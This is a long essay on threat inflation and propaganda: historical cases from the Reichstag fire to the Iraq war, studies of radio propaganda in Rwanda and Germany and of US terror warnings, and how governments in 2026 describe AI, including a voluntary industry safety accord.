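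Wikiwand's *Nuremberg Diary* reproduces the exchange from Gilbert's 1947 book of that name. Göring did not say this in court, and Gilbert wrote up such conversations from memory after leaving the cells, so the wording may not be exact. Göring also had a motive to make the claim, because the Nazis look less exceptional if every government manipulates its people. The remark is good evidence of how one Nazi leader thought about public opinion, but not of how democracies work.

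Scholars of foreign policy use "threat inflation" to mean presenting a danger as greater, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) lists four signs of it. Leaders may make claims that disinterested experts would not find plausible. They may assume the worst on every question, even when the questions are largely unrelated. They may accept weak intelligence that supports the alarming view but hold other intelligence to a much higher standard. Or they may argue in a circle, for example by treating a dictator's hostility as proof that he has weapons, and the weapons as proof of his hostility.

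All four signs concern what the evidence supported at the time. A leader can therefore exaggerate a danger that turns out to be real, or honestly warn of one that never occurs.

### The Reichstag fire, 1933

Fire badly damaged the German parliament building on 27 February 1933, four weeks after Hitler became chancellor and six days before an election. Police arrested Marinus van der Lubbe, a 24-year-old Dutch militant, at the scene. He confessed and insisted that he had acted alone. Rudolf Diels, who ran the Prussian political police, later wrote that he had told Hitler that night that van der Lubbe acted alone, and that Hitler refused to listen.

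The government told the public that the fire was part of a communist attempt to overthrow the state. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Reichstag Fire Decree* calls this account false. Göring, then in charge of the Prussian police, said they had found plans at the Communist Party's headquarters for an uprising. He promised to publish the plans but never did.

President Hindenburg signed an emergency decree the next day. The translation in German History in Documents and Images opens by calling the decree a defence against communist violence, but its provisions are not limited to communists. It suspended freedom of speech, the press, assembly and association "until further notice", along with the privacy of letters and telephone calls. It let the national government take over any state that failed to restore order, and it made arson punishable by death.

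Police arrested thousands of communists, and the government shut down opposition newspapers. In March it used the decree to take control of the states the Nazis did not already govern. On 23 March, with every communist deputy in custody, in hiding or abroad, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it.

Almost nobody in Germany could safely contradict the official story. Exiles could, but some answered with propaganda of their own, including a widely read book that used invented evidence to blame the Nazis for the fire. The official story suffered its worst setback in December 1933, when a German court convicted van der Lubbe but, for lack of evidence, acquitted the four communists on trial with him. The decree stayed in force until 1945 despite the acquittals.

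Historians still argue about who set the Reichstag fire. Most accept that van der Lubbe did it alone, as Fritz Tobias argued in detail around 1960. Benjamin Carter Hett argues that one man could not have started so large a blaze so quickly and that Nazi stormtroopers were probably involved. In 2019 German newspapers published an old affidavit in which a former stormtrooper said he had driven van der Lubbe to the building, and that it was already smoking when they arrived. Some historians think that Hitler sincerely expected an uprising. On any of these accounts, the government had no good evidence of an uprising when it suspended Germans' rights.

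The Reichstag fire was only part of what destroyed German democracy. Hindenburg had been ruling through emergency decrees since 1930 and had signed one restricting the press on 4 February 1933. Within a day of the fire, the government had used it as a reason to go much further.

### Truman's speech on Greece and Turkey, 1947

In February 1947 Britain told the United States that it could no longer afford to support Turkey or Greece, whose government was fighting communist guerrillas. According to an internal memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, American envoys expected Greece's government and economy to collapse within weeks without help. The memorandum also shows that officials thought the rest of the Middle East would fall under Russian control too if Greece and Turkey lost their independence.

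President Harry Truman called congressional leaders to the White House on 27 February. His secretary of state, George Marshall, read them a statement. Marshall's deputy, Dean Acheson, later recalled that Marshall had "flubbed" it and that he had stepped in to rescue the argument. The text of the statement in the George C. Marshall Foundation's *The Truman Doctrine* (2014) suggests that Acheson exaggerated. Marshall warned of the first in a series of crises that might extend Soviet domination to Europe, the Middle East and Asia. That was a frightening message, though he may have read it too calmly. Acheson was more vivid, calling Greece "the rotten apple that would infect the whole barrel", according to slides from the National Archives.

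The meeting is best known for the advice Truman reportedly received from Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, to "scare the hell out of the American people". The quote appears in many accounts, including the Council on Foreign Relations' *Remembering the Truman Doctrine*, but Vandenberg may never have said it. *War in Iraq* (Freedman, 2004) uses him as the first example in a long tradition of overstatement.

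The evidence for the line is thin. *The Truman Doctrine Speech* (Kernell, 1976) notes that it is missing from Vandenberg's memoirs, and the senator's files contain no diary entry about the meeting. The wording also varies between accounts. The historian Eric Goldman, whose book came out after Vandenberg's death, wrote that Vandenberg said it as he left. In a milder version in the Los Angeles Times (1997), Vandenberg promised his support if Truman would say the same things to Congress and the country.

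There is better evidence that Truman chose strong language deliberately. He wrote in his memoirs that the first draft of his speech sounded like "an investment prospectus", and that he changed "should" to "must" in its key sentence because he wanted no hedging. Marshall, who was on his way to talks in Moscow, protested that the rhetoric was too strong. Officials in Washington replied that Congress would not act without it.

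On 12 March Truman asked Congress for $400 million for the two countries. He said that nearly every nation had to choose between a free way of life and one resting on "terror and oppression", and that the United States must support free peoples resisting subjugation. The diplomat George Kennan thought this commitment was far too broad, since almost any country with problems could ask for help.

Greece's emergency was real, but Truman's speech made it look more like part of a Soviet plan than the evidence supported. Peace History's *Immaculate Deception*, which is very critical of Truman, points out that Stalin kept a 1944 agreement with Churchill to stay out of Greece. But the guerrillas did get help from communist Yugoslavia, Albania and Bulgaria, and Stalin had demanded military bases from Turkey. American officials had reasons to suspect Moscow, though they were too quick to treat every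 communist as its agent.

Truman's opponents answered him publicly. Henry Wallace, a former vice president, went on national radio to call him "the best salesman Communism ever had". Senators from both parties expressed doubts, and Congress debated the aid for two months before approving it by 67 votes to 23 in the Senate and 287 to 107 in the House. But the Senate Foreign Relations Committee also held secret hearings, and its *Legislative Origins of the Truman Doctrine* (1973) made them public only after 26 years.

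Some historians blame the speech for a wave of fear that later made Senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt for communists possible. Kernell tested this with a Gallup poll taken two weeks after the speech. The speech had got people's attention. Of those polled, 84% had heard or read about it, and the share naming foreign affairs as the country's most important problem had risen from 22% in December to 54%. By September that share had fallen back to 28%.

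The poll gives little sign of mass panic. Among people with an opinion, 66% of those who knew about the speech wanted to ban the Communist Party, compared with 76% of those who didn't know about it. Education explains much of that gap, but even among people with similar education and voting history, Kernell found that those who knew about the speech were not generally more anti-communist. Those who wanted a ban were also hardly more likely to support the aid, and whether people approved of Truman mattered more.

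Kernell's data have an important gap, because the poll asked about communists at home rather than fear of the Soviet Union, and Gallup had not asked about banning the Communist Party until after the speech. The results count against the idea that Truman's speech immediately terrified the country, but it may have had a slower effect. Nine days later, Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees, which probably did more than any phrase in the speech to suggest that there were enemies at home. Clark Clifford, who had made the speech more forceful, conceded about thirty years later that its rhetoric had perhaps been overheated.

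Historians disagree more sharply about a second alarm, in March 1948. General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Germany, cabled Washington that war might come suddenly. He later said he had written the cable because the army wanted a strong message to help restore conscription. History News Network contrasts Frank Kofsky, who thinks Truman's administration fabricated the war scare, with Robert Ferrell, who thinks Truman was frightened. Both could be partly right, since Truman may have been frightened even if Clay wrote the cable to help the army.

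### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In October 1957 the Soviet Union put the satellite Sputnik into orbit, using a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American intelligence agencies knew very little about how many of these intercontinental missiles the Soviets were building. CIA (1975), an internal history, calls this an "information gap of major proportions". In December 1957 the agencies judged that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might already be a crash effort.

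By 1960, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have dozens of missiles ready to launch within about a year, and possibly far more. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* gives a range of 140 to 200 by the middle of 1961. Army and navy intelligence expected about 140, while the air force, which would receive most of the money for American land-based missiles, expected a number near the top of the range. State Department analysts also chose the high end, though they had no missiles to buy, so self-interest may not fully explain the air force's estimate.

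Democrats, including Senator John F. Kennedy, told voters that President Eisenhower had let the country fall behind the Soviet Union in missiles. Eisenhower doubted it, but the public had no way to check either side's claims. His U-2 spy planes had found no sign of a large missile force, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and he could not publish the pictures without admitting to the flights. The Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960, which exposed the flights and ended them.

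Kennedy had some access to the intelligence but did not control it. According to Military Wiki, the director of the CIA told him and his running mate, Lyndon Johnson, in July 1960 about the conflicting estimates of Soviet missile strength. Kennedy kept talking about a missile gap, and historians disagree about whether he believed in it or found it too useful to give up. He emphasised the more alarming estimates, but official experts considered a large Soviet force plausible, so by Kaufmann's first test he was not clearly inflating the threat.

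The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also wanted Americans to believe in the missile gap, and boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The *National Intelligence Estimate* of September 1961 said that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". American politicians who repeated the claim unwittingly helped him bluff.

Satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles. According to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, Kennedy's new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, went through the photographs in January 1961 and found none of the large, conspicuous launchers. In February he said there was no evidence of a big Soviet effort. The September estimate of 10 to 25 Soviet missiles was still too high, as Weapons and Warfare notes, and the usual figure today is about four. In October McNamara's deputy, Roswell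 Gilpatric, announced that the United States was well ahead.

By then Kennedy had asked Congress to build missiles and missile submarines faster, and he did not reverse course. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Kennedy had other reasons for the build-up, such as making American forces harder to destroy in a surprise attack, so the imaginary gap does not explain all of it. Some historians think Gilpatric's announcement was itself dangerous, because it exposed Khrushchev's weakness and gave him a reason to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

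### The case for invading Iraq, 2002 and 2003

Until 2002, the main American worry about Saddam Hussein was that he might attack his neighbours, and most experts thought the United States could deter him. Condoleezza Rice, later President George W. Bush's national security adviser, wrote in 2000 that any weapons of mass destruction Iraq acquired would be unusable, because using them would bring "national obliteration".

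Kaufmann describes how the administration then made a different case. It said that no threat could deter Saddam, that he was working with al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that he had chemical and biological weapons and would soon have nuclear ones. Together these claims made a regional danger look like a direct threat to American cities. Any one of them alone would have been much less alarming, because a dictator with terrible weapons can still be deterred, and one who helps terrorists can do less harm if he has no such weapons to give them.

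The claim linking Iraq to al-Qaeda was the weakest. It rested partly on a report that Mohammed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers, had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague in April 2001. The report came from a single informant, and the FBI and CIA both concluded that the meeting never took place. Vice President Dick Cheney still called the report credible in September 2002. Bush acknowledged a year later, after the invasion, that there was no evidence of Iraqi involvement in the attacks.

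Officials also exaggerated how close Iraq had come to a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War. Bush said inspectors had found that Iraq was six months away. The inspectors had estimated that Iraq needed at least 18 months, and more probably four or five years, to produce enough enriched uranium. By the end of 1992 they had removed or destroyed the programme's equipment. In January 2003, after returning to Iraq, they reported finding no evidence that the programme had restarted. In March, less than two weeks before the invasion, they told the United Nations that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were fakes.

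Kaufmann attributes the errors to leaders who knew what policy they wanted and picked the intelligence that suited it, rather than to the intelligence agencies. Later inquiries only partly support this view. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in July 2004 that most of the main judgments in the agencies' October 2002 estimate were overstated or unsupported. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" about nearly all of Iraq's weapons. Neither found that officials had forced analysts to change their conclusions, though the commission had no authority to examine how politicians used the intelligence.

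A 2008 Senate Intelligence Committee report compared what officials had said about Iraq before the war with the intelligence they had at the time. It found that their statements about weapons generally matched the intelligence, but often left out the analysts' disagreements. The intelligence on weapons later proved wrong. The report also found that officials' claims of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda contradicted the government's own analysts.

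British inquiries reached a similar view of Tony Blair's government. In March 2002 the government's intelligence committee described the information on Iraq's weapons as "sporadic and patchy". That September Blair wrote in the foreword to a public dossier that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The Chilcot inquiry concluded in 2016 that ministers had presented the threat with a certainty that was not justified, but it did not find that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text.

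Robin (2013), in *Bush Did Not Simply Lie in the Run-up to the Iraq War*, thinks the familiar story of a president who made things up is too simple. He argues that Bush's reasoning was well within the normal range of national security debate, on the left as well as the right, and finds that more disturbing than lying. An unnamed official made a similar but less critical point to ABC News, saying that the administration had not lied and it was "just a matter of emphasis". "Emphasis" describes the nuclear claims better than the Prague story, which officials kept repeating after their own investigators had rejected it.

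Unlike Germans in 1933, Americans could openly oppose their government's case for war with Iraq. Inspectors, foreign governments and independent experts publicly disputed it, but in October 2002 Congress authorised force by large majorities. Kaufmann blames this on the president's authority in foreign affairs, his control over which intelligence became public, his power to redefine the issue, the weakness of the press and opposition, and the shock of the 2001 attacks. In *Selling the Market Short?* (2005), Krebs and Kaufmann disagree about why public debate failed.

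The shock of the September 11 attacks may deserve more weight than Kaufmann gives it. In a Time/CNN poll taken two days after the attacks, 78% of Americans already thought it likely that Saddam was involved. Almost two years later, 69% still thought so in a Washington Post poll. Officials encouraged and benefited from a false belief that they did not have to create.

The truth emerged quickly once American troops could search the country. In 2004, more than a year after the invasion, their weapons experts reported that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, though Saddam had hoped to resume work after sanctions ended.

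### Churchill and German air power in the 1930s

Churchill held no government post when he began warning that Germany was secretly building an air force. On 28 November 1934 he told the House of Commons that the German air force would be at least as strong as Britain's within a year, nearly 50% stronger by the end of 1936 and nearly twice as strong in 1937. He added that a week or ten days of heavy bombing could kill or maim 30,000 to 40,000 Londoners and drive three or four million people into the countryside.

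Stanley Baldwin, who answered for the government, had much better access to official intelligence. He said that Germany's strength was less than half of Britain's in Europe and that Britain would still be nearly 50% ahead there a year later. In March 1935 Hitler told British ministers that Germany had already caught up. He was bluffing, but German production was growing much faster than Baldwin had expected. In May Baldwin admitted to the Commons that his estimate of the future had been "completely wrong". The government's reassurance misled the public more than its critic's alarm did.

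Some of Churchill's figures were also wrong. Germany probably took longer than a year to match Britain, and some of his later totals for German front-line aircraft were too high. Part of the difficulty was deciding what to count, since including reserves and training aircraft gave a far larger total than counting only squadrons ready to fight. His predictions about bombing were less accurate. German bombs killed about 7,000 people in Britain in all of September 1940, the first month of the Blitz, and Londoners did not flee in their millions.

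Churchill also misjudged what the German air force could do at the time. In September 1938 one of its generals, Hellmuth Felmy, reported that it could not win a decisive air war against Britain from bases in Germany. It became far more dangerous in 1940, when Germany conquered France and the Low Countries and gained airfields across the Channel. But Churchill was right that Germany was rearming for war and that Britain needed stronger air defences soon, and these points mattered most.

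Much of his information came from officials and officers who showed him secret material because they thought the government was too complacent. Ministers often disputed his figures. The government began expanding the air force in 1934 and sped up the programme in 1935. It is hard to say how much of that was his doing, because ministers were also reading alarming reports. Historians could check the numbers properly only after the war, using captured German records.

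The exaggeration may have backfired. Churchill had wanted fear of bombing to make Britain rearm and stand firm, but the same fear could lead a cautious prime minister to make almost any concession to avoid war. Many British leaders feared that bombers would devastate London within days, and some historians think this made Neville Chamberlain more willing to give Hitler part of Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938.

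### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Was the threat real? | Who controlled the information? | Could people reverse what followed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichstag fire | The fire was, but not the uprising | The government, which silenced its critics | Only after defeat in 1945 |
| Greece and Turkey | Yes, though Moscow's role was overstated | The administration, but critics spoke freely | Congress controlled the aid; the wider commitment lasted decades |
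| Missile gap | Soviet missiles existed, but very few | Intelligence agencies, which lacked good evidence | In principle, but the build-up continued |
| Iraq | A hostile regime without the claimed weapons or alliance | The American and British governments, with inspectors as a partial check | The legal authority, yes; the invasion, no |
| German air power | Yes, though some figures were too high | The British government, with leaks to Churchill | Parliament could change the air programme each year |

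Each alarm was based on something real, even if that was only a burning building. This makes threat inflation hard to recognise, because a leader can always point to the true part. It also means that a danger can be real even when a leader exaggerates it. Churchill made errors in his arithmetic in 1934, but someone who stopped listening to him because of them would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

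Secret information could favour reassurance as well as alarm. Eisenhower had reassuring photographs that he could not show anyone, while Baldwin's privileged access to intelligence made a mistaken reassurance sound authoritative. Secrecy consistently delayed correction. The public learned the truth about the missile gap after about four years, and about Iraq's weapons only after the invasion that those weapons were supposed to justify. Gilbert's objection to Göring was partly right, because opponents in the democracies could contradict the leader and official inquiries later published much of the evidence. But free debate did not stop the Iraq war, and the inquiries came too late to prevent it.

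The Reichstag decree is the only one of the five cases in which a leader used an alarm to suspend a whole country's basic rights. It had no end date, and the people who might have demanded one were soon in prison or exile. In Britain, by contrast, Parliament gave the government sweeping authority over people and property in August 1939, but only for one year at a time, and those powers lapsed in February 1946. They ended even though the danger in 1939 was far greater than the one in 1933. Whether emergency powers become permanent therefore depends less on the size of the threat than on whether they expire automatically and whether an independent parliament can refuse to renew them.

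Even an ordinary law can stay in force long after the reason for it has been disproved. Congress authorised war in Iraq in 2002 partly because of claims that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. It did not repeal the authorisation until December 2025, more than two decades after American inspectors had found that the weapons did not exist.

These cases cannot show how often leaders inflate threats, because historians study them for the part fear played. Accurate warnings that led to quiet, sensible precautions get much less attention, as do reassurances that proved correct.

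## Measured effects of official warnings and propaganda

The historical cases show leaders using fear, but not how much their words changed what people did. Germans who heard on the radio that communists had set fire to the Reichstag also saw police arresting communists and opposition newspapers closing, so we can't tell from these events alone how much the broadcasts influenced them. Researchers have to compare people who lived through the same events but heard different messages. Governments don't distribute propaganda at random, but hills can block radio signals from reaching some places and not others, which allows a similar comparison.

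### How hills create a natural experiment

In 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority took over the government and organised the murder of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority in about three months. Soldiers and militias led the killing, but hundreds of thousands of civilians took part. The radio station RTLM, which Hutu hardliners had launched the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much the station added to the violence.

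He could not simply compare villages that did and didn't receive RTLM. The main transmitter stood on a mountain in the north-west, where leading extremists had their political base. The north also had fewer Tutsis to attack, and the rebel army that eventually ended the genocide was advancing from there. Villages with good reception might therefore have seen less violence even if the broadcasts drove people to kill.

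Yanagizawa-Drott used broadcasting engineers' software to predict RTLM's reception in every 90-metre square of the country, based on the position and power of its two transmitters and a digital map of the terrain. From this he calculated what share of each village could receive the station. He then adjusted for each village's distance from the transmitter, altitude and hilliness, because these affect reception and might also affect violence. Finally, he compared villages only with others in the same commune, a local district.

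After these adjustments, most of the remaining difference in reception depends on whether a hill happens to stand between the village and the transmitter. Two villages in one commune can be equally high and equally far away, yet only one has a clear line to the mountain. That has nothing obvious to do with politics, so the villages should otherwise be alike on average. In simplified form, the equation he estimated is

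log(h) = βr + village characteristics + commune effect + chance,

where *h* is the number of people prosecuted for taking part in the genocide, *r* is the share of the village with reception, and β measures the effect of the broadcasts. The commune effect is a separate constant for each commune, which removes anything that its villages have in common.

Yanagizawa-Drott found no significant link between reception and the villages' other measurable characteristics. That doesn't rule out a difference he could not measure, but he also ran the comparison with another station, which did not call for genocide, and its reception made no difference to violence. If villages with good reception had been more violent for some other reason, such as better contact with the outside world, violence should also have been higher where the other station's reception was good.

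### RTLM's share of the violence

RTLM reached only a small part of the typical village. An increase of one standard deviation in reception, or about 23 percentage points, was associated with 12% to 13% more people taking part in the violence. If that relationship held at every level of reception, a village with full reception would have had roughly two-thirds more participants than one with none. That figure is an extrapolation, because only about a tenth of the 1,065 villages had reception across at least half of their area.

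Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 of the 509,000 prosecutions, or 10%, to RTLM. The share was much higher for organised militia violence. He estimated that the station added 6,000 militia members in villages that received it and another 16,000 through its influence on neighbouring villages, together about 29% of the 77,000 prosecutions for militia violence. The other 29,000 or so prosecutions he attributed to the station were 7% of the 432,000 for less organised violence.

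The 10% is a share of the people who took part, not of the deaths. Militias probably did most of the killing, so RTLM's share of the deaths could have been larger. The estimate also depends on how well the model captures what spread between villages. If word of mouth carried news of the broadcasts to every village, comparing villages would miss that part of the effect.

Besides stirring up hatred, RTLM told listeners that the government would not punish people who killed Tutsis or took their property, and that it would treat Hutus who refused to join in as accomplices of the enemy. The army and militias did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. Someone could therefore have joined in because of the broadcasts without believing anything RTLM said about Tutsis. Hill-level data can't distinguish persuasion from fear of punishment or hope of loot.

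### The objections of Straus and Danning

In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), the political scientist Scott Straus had already argued that RTLM was not a primary cause of the genocide and that its broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. He interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, and most said that local people had recruited them. He also found that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing, so they could not have started it.

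Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less than they seem to. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate that RTLM caused 10% of participation leaves 90% to other causes. He also thinks that RTLM persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face. A man recruited by a neighbour could truthfully tell an interviewer that the radio had not persuaded him, even if it had persuaded the neighbour. *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a post on the political science blog Good Authority about an early draft of the radio study, argued that an average effect can't disprove Straus's claim that the messages needed a violent setting to work. In a 2019 chapter, Straus still rejected widespread direct effects but accepted "marginal and conditional" ones, and thought RTLM had instigated some attacks, particularly around the capital.

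Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that being able to receive a station is not the same as listening to it. Studies from Zambia and Kenya describe people carrying radios to the fields and listening in groups. Much of Rwanda's farmland is on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. One militia member listened to the radio on the roof of his shop in the mornings, then told people what he had heard. Danning also notes that 34% of households owned a radio, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20% of the population could receive RTLM at home. This gap is weak evidence, since a family could have bought its radio to hear the older government station.

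Errors of this kind usually hide a real effect rather than create a false one. If people in villages marked as out of range were listening on a nearby hillside, the two groups of villages were more alike than they appear in the data, and comparing them would understate the broadcasts' effect. But Danning identifies one problem that could bias the result in either direction. Families had some choice between living on a hillside and living in a valley, and if the local terrain influenced that choice, the errors in measuring who could hear RTLM would not be random.

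He also tested whether knowing a village's radio reception helps to predict its violence. He fitted a model to part of the data and used it to predict which of two villages in the rest had more participants. The predictions were right 64.4% of the time with the radio data and 64.5% without it. Radio was therefore not one of the main reasons some villages were more violent than others. But the test can easily miss a modest effect. Aspirin, for example, helps to prevent repeat heart attacks, yet knowing which patients take it would hardly improve a forecast of who will have one.

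Danning also cites a study by the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, which compared whole communes and found no link between RTLM's reception and killing. This isn't a strong objection either, because the study relies on differences between communes, which Yanagizawa-Drott removed. Reception was better in the north, where there were fewer Tutsis, and this could have hidden an effect.

Danning discloses that he worked for the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, an American free-speech group with an interest in the answer. He concedes that the broadcasts probably had some effect, but the title of his announcement on the group's website, *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, leaves this out. People who read only the title would think he had found much more than he did.

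### German radio before and after Hitler took power

German data answer part of Danning's objection. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) also predicted signal strength from the position of transmitters. But they had local records of radio subscriptions, so they could check that a stronger signal meant more listeners.

Radio's effect on support for the Nazis changed when control of the stations changed hands. In 1929 the democratic government began to broadcast political news that favoured it, and the Nazis had almost no access to the airwaves. Over the next few years, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in places with good reception. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the stations switched to Nazi propaganda. By the election on 5 March, radio was winning the party votes.

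This reversal is strong evidence that the content of the broadcasts mattered. If radio owners had simply been richer or more urban people who disliked the Nazis, they would not have changed so much in five weeks. The Reichstag fire and the arrests that followed happened during the same campaign, but they affected places with and without good reception, so they can't easily explain a difference between them. The fire and arrests could still have made the broadcasts more persuasive.

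After the election, radio helped the Nazis recruit party members, but this is weaker evidence of persuasion because joining the party had become useful to anyone who wanted a job or a promotion. Adena and colleagues also found that under the dictatorship, in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, better reception led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities and write anti-Semitic letters to the Nazi newspaper Der Stürmer. Where anti-Semitism had historically been low, better reception had the opposite effect.

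Nazi propaganda backfired in some places even though the regime had by then silenced nearly every rival voice in Germany. Listeners there may have found it repellent or stopped trusting the radio altogether, but Adena and colleagues compared places, not individuals, so they couldn't observe how any listener reacted. Their result also shows how an average can hide opposite effects. If a campaign raised hostility by 10% in half the country and lowered it by 10% in the other half, a researcher who looked only at the average might conclude it had done nothing.

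### American terror warnings and presidential approval

An official warning on national television reaches almost everyone at once, so researchers can't compare places that heard it with places that didn't. Robb Willer, then a graduate student in sociology at Cornell University, compared weeks instead. According to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004), he used The Washington Post to date the US government's terror warnings between February 2001 and May 2004, and looked at President George W. Bush's ratings in Gallup polls.

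Bush's approval rose by an average of 2.75 points in the week after each warning, according to press coverage quoted by the blog Southerly Buster (2004). Approval of his handling of the economy also rose, though the terror warnings did not concern the economy. The effect lasted about a week, perhaps two. A single Gallup poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so Willer could detect a rise of this size only by averaging over many warnings.

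The effect of an official warning is hard to isolate because governments issue warnings when something else is happening. In March 2002 the Bush administration introduced a colour-coded scale of five levels, from green to red. It raised the level to orange, the second highest, on 17 March 2003, and the invasion of Iraq began within three days. Bush's approval in Gallup's polls rose from 58% to 71%, but Americans commonly rally behind a president when a war starts. The level went up again on 21 December 2003, eight days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein.

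Willer adjusted for the war in Afghanistan, the start of the Iraq war and Saddam's capture, but not for other good news. Adjustment also has limits when two events come so close together, because the statistical model has to divide one jump between the warning and the war with little data on how much each contributed.

Bush's approval also fell for most of the period after reaching 90% in September 2001, so the size of any rise depends on what his rating would have been without the warning. The same problem arose with support for the British prime minister, Theresa May. Researchers had reported that the 2017 Manchester bombing reduced her support, but the effect disappeared when Horiuchi and Johnson accounted for how her support was already changing.

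Low approval could even have prompted the warnings. Whitaker, in *Terrorism warnings as strategic appeals*, treats them as a way for politicians to seek favourable attention. If officials tended to issue warnings after an unusually bad poll, approval would often have risen the next week anyway, because unusually bad results are partly due to chance. Willer was more certain than his method justified when he said "now we have statistical science to confirm it", as quoted in The New York Sun's *Election Desk*.

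Other studies of the alerts reached conflicting results. The political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver analysed national surveys and repeated surveys in Michigan. They found that orange alerts made people more concerned about another attack but had no overall effect on Bush's approval. Silver told The State News (2004) that higher alert levels had helped Bush shortly after the September 11 attacks but later hurt him. Brigitte Nacos and colleagues found in 2006 that news of terrorist threats increased both fear and support for Bush. Their study covered video messages from Osama bin Laden as well as changes in the alert level, so it does not isolate the effect of the government's own warnings.

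START's *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Government Terror Warnings* describes an internet experiment that Willer and a colleague ran before the 2008 election. An experiment avoids the problem of timing. They expected the threat of terrorism to help John McCain, the candidate from Bush's party, as most earlier research had suggested, but it did not. Willer thought discontent with Bush's approach to terrorism might be the reason. A frightened public may have rallied to a popular president in 2001 and been less willing to do so after the Iraq war.

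If warnings did raise approval, the administration had a political incentive to issue them, though that doesn't show that any of them was dishonest.

### How far the results apply where people have many sources

We can infer little about an open society today from the sizes of the effects in Germany and Rwanda. Part of RTLM's influence came from the state's power to kill people who disobeyed. Americans who ignored an orange alert faced no punishment from the government, and people in a democracy who ignore an official warning about AI face none either. Joining in a massacre is also very different from changing an answer to a pollster.

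The conditions that made propaganda effective are more likely to apply elsewhere. One is control of the channel, since German radio hurt the Nazis before they controlled it and helped them afterward. Another is whether competing messages reach people. At the time of the genocide, Rwanda had between 30 and 60 independent newspapers with a wide range of political views, but few people in the countryside could read them, and most got their news only from the radio. Even in a country with hundreds of outlets, many people can hear only one side, some of them by choice.

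Access to a rival broadcaster can change political behaviour, but it does not always do so. Danning reviews a study which found that Russia's only independent television station influenced how well the main opposition parties did. Another study he cites found no link between reception of West German television and protests against the East German regime. In Croatian villages that could pick up Serbian radio, more people supported extreme nationalist parties. The programmes were meant for Serbs, but their hostile messages, coming from a recent enemy, seem to have hardened Croats against Serbs.

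People's existing beliefs matter in open societies too. The political scientist Mueller (2018) argues that people choose which dangers to fear from the many that others warn them about. Americans accepted warnings about terrorism but were unmoved by warnings about genetically modified food, and many were not much affected by those about global warming. An official warning about AI would probably be more persuasive to people who already distrust technology companies than to people who think the danger is a hoax, and it could make the second group more hostile. Experiments on AI messages have mostly reported average effects, which could hide such a split.

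Governments could measure the effects of warnings better than Willer could. Officials could send a non-urgent warning, such as advice about AI-generated scams, to a random half of districts a month before the rest, and survey people in both halves to see whether the warning made people more careful, more frightened or more favourable to the government. This would be wrong for an immediate danger, because people in the other half would go without the warning for a month.

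Having many news outlets also protects the public less than it seems to if they all depend on one source. Thousands of American newspapers and stations could criticise a terror alert, but none of them could see the secret intelligence behind it, and the same problem weakened the debate before the Iraq war. A similar problem could arise with AI when only a company and a few officials know what an unreleased model can do. Giving independent evaluators access to the model could solve this in a way that adding more commentators would not.

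## How governments now talk about AI

On 29 September 2026, three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned, President Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page safety accord with him, and that evening he ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Official texts like these are good evidence of how a government frames AI, because their authors and dates are known, but readers can't tell from them whether anyone was persuaded.

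The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* prints most of the accord. Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The accord lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems as dangers, but does not list extinction. None of the four commitments limits the pace of development, although Dario Amodei, one of the signatories, had called for such a limit two weeks earlier.

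Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, and it doesn't say what the auditors must test, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could still punish a company for breaking such a public promise. The signatories said the checks would give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended". But the auditors report to the company's board, so the public might never hear about a bad result.

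### A new name for the same technology

The White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) applies only to the executive branch. Its stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" first came into use (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). The order mentions "limitless opportunities" and no dangers.

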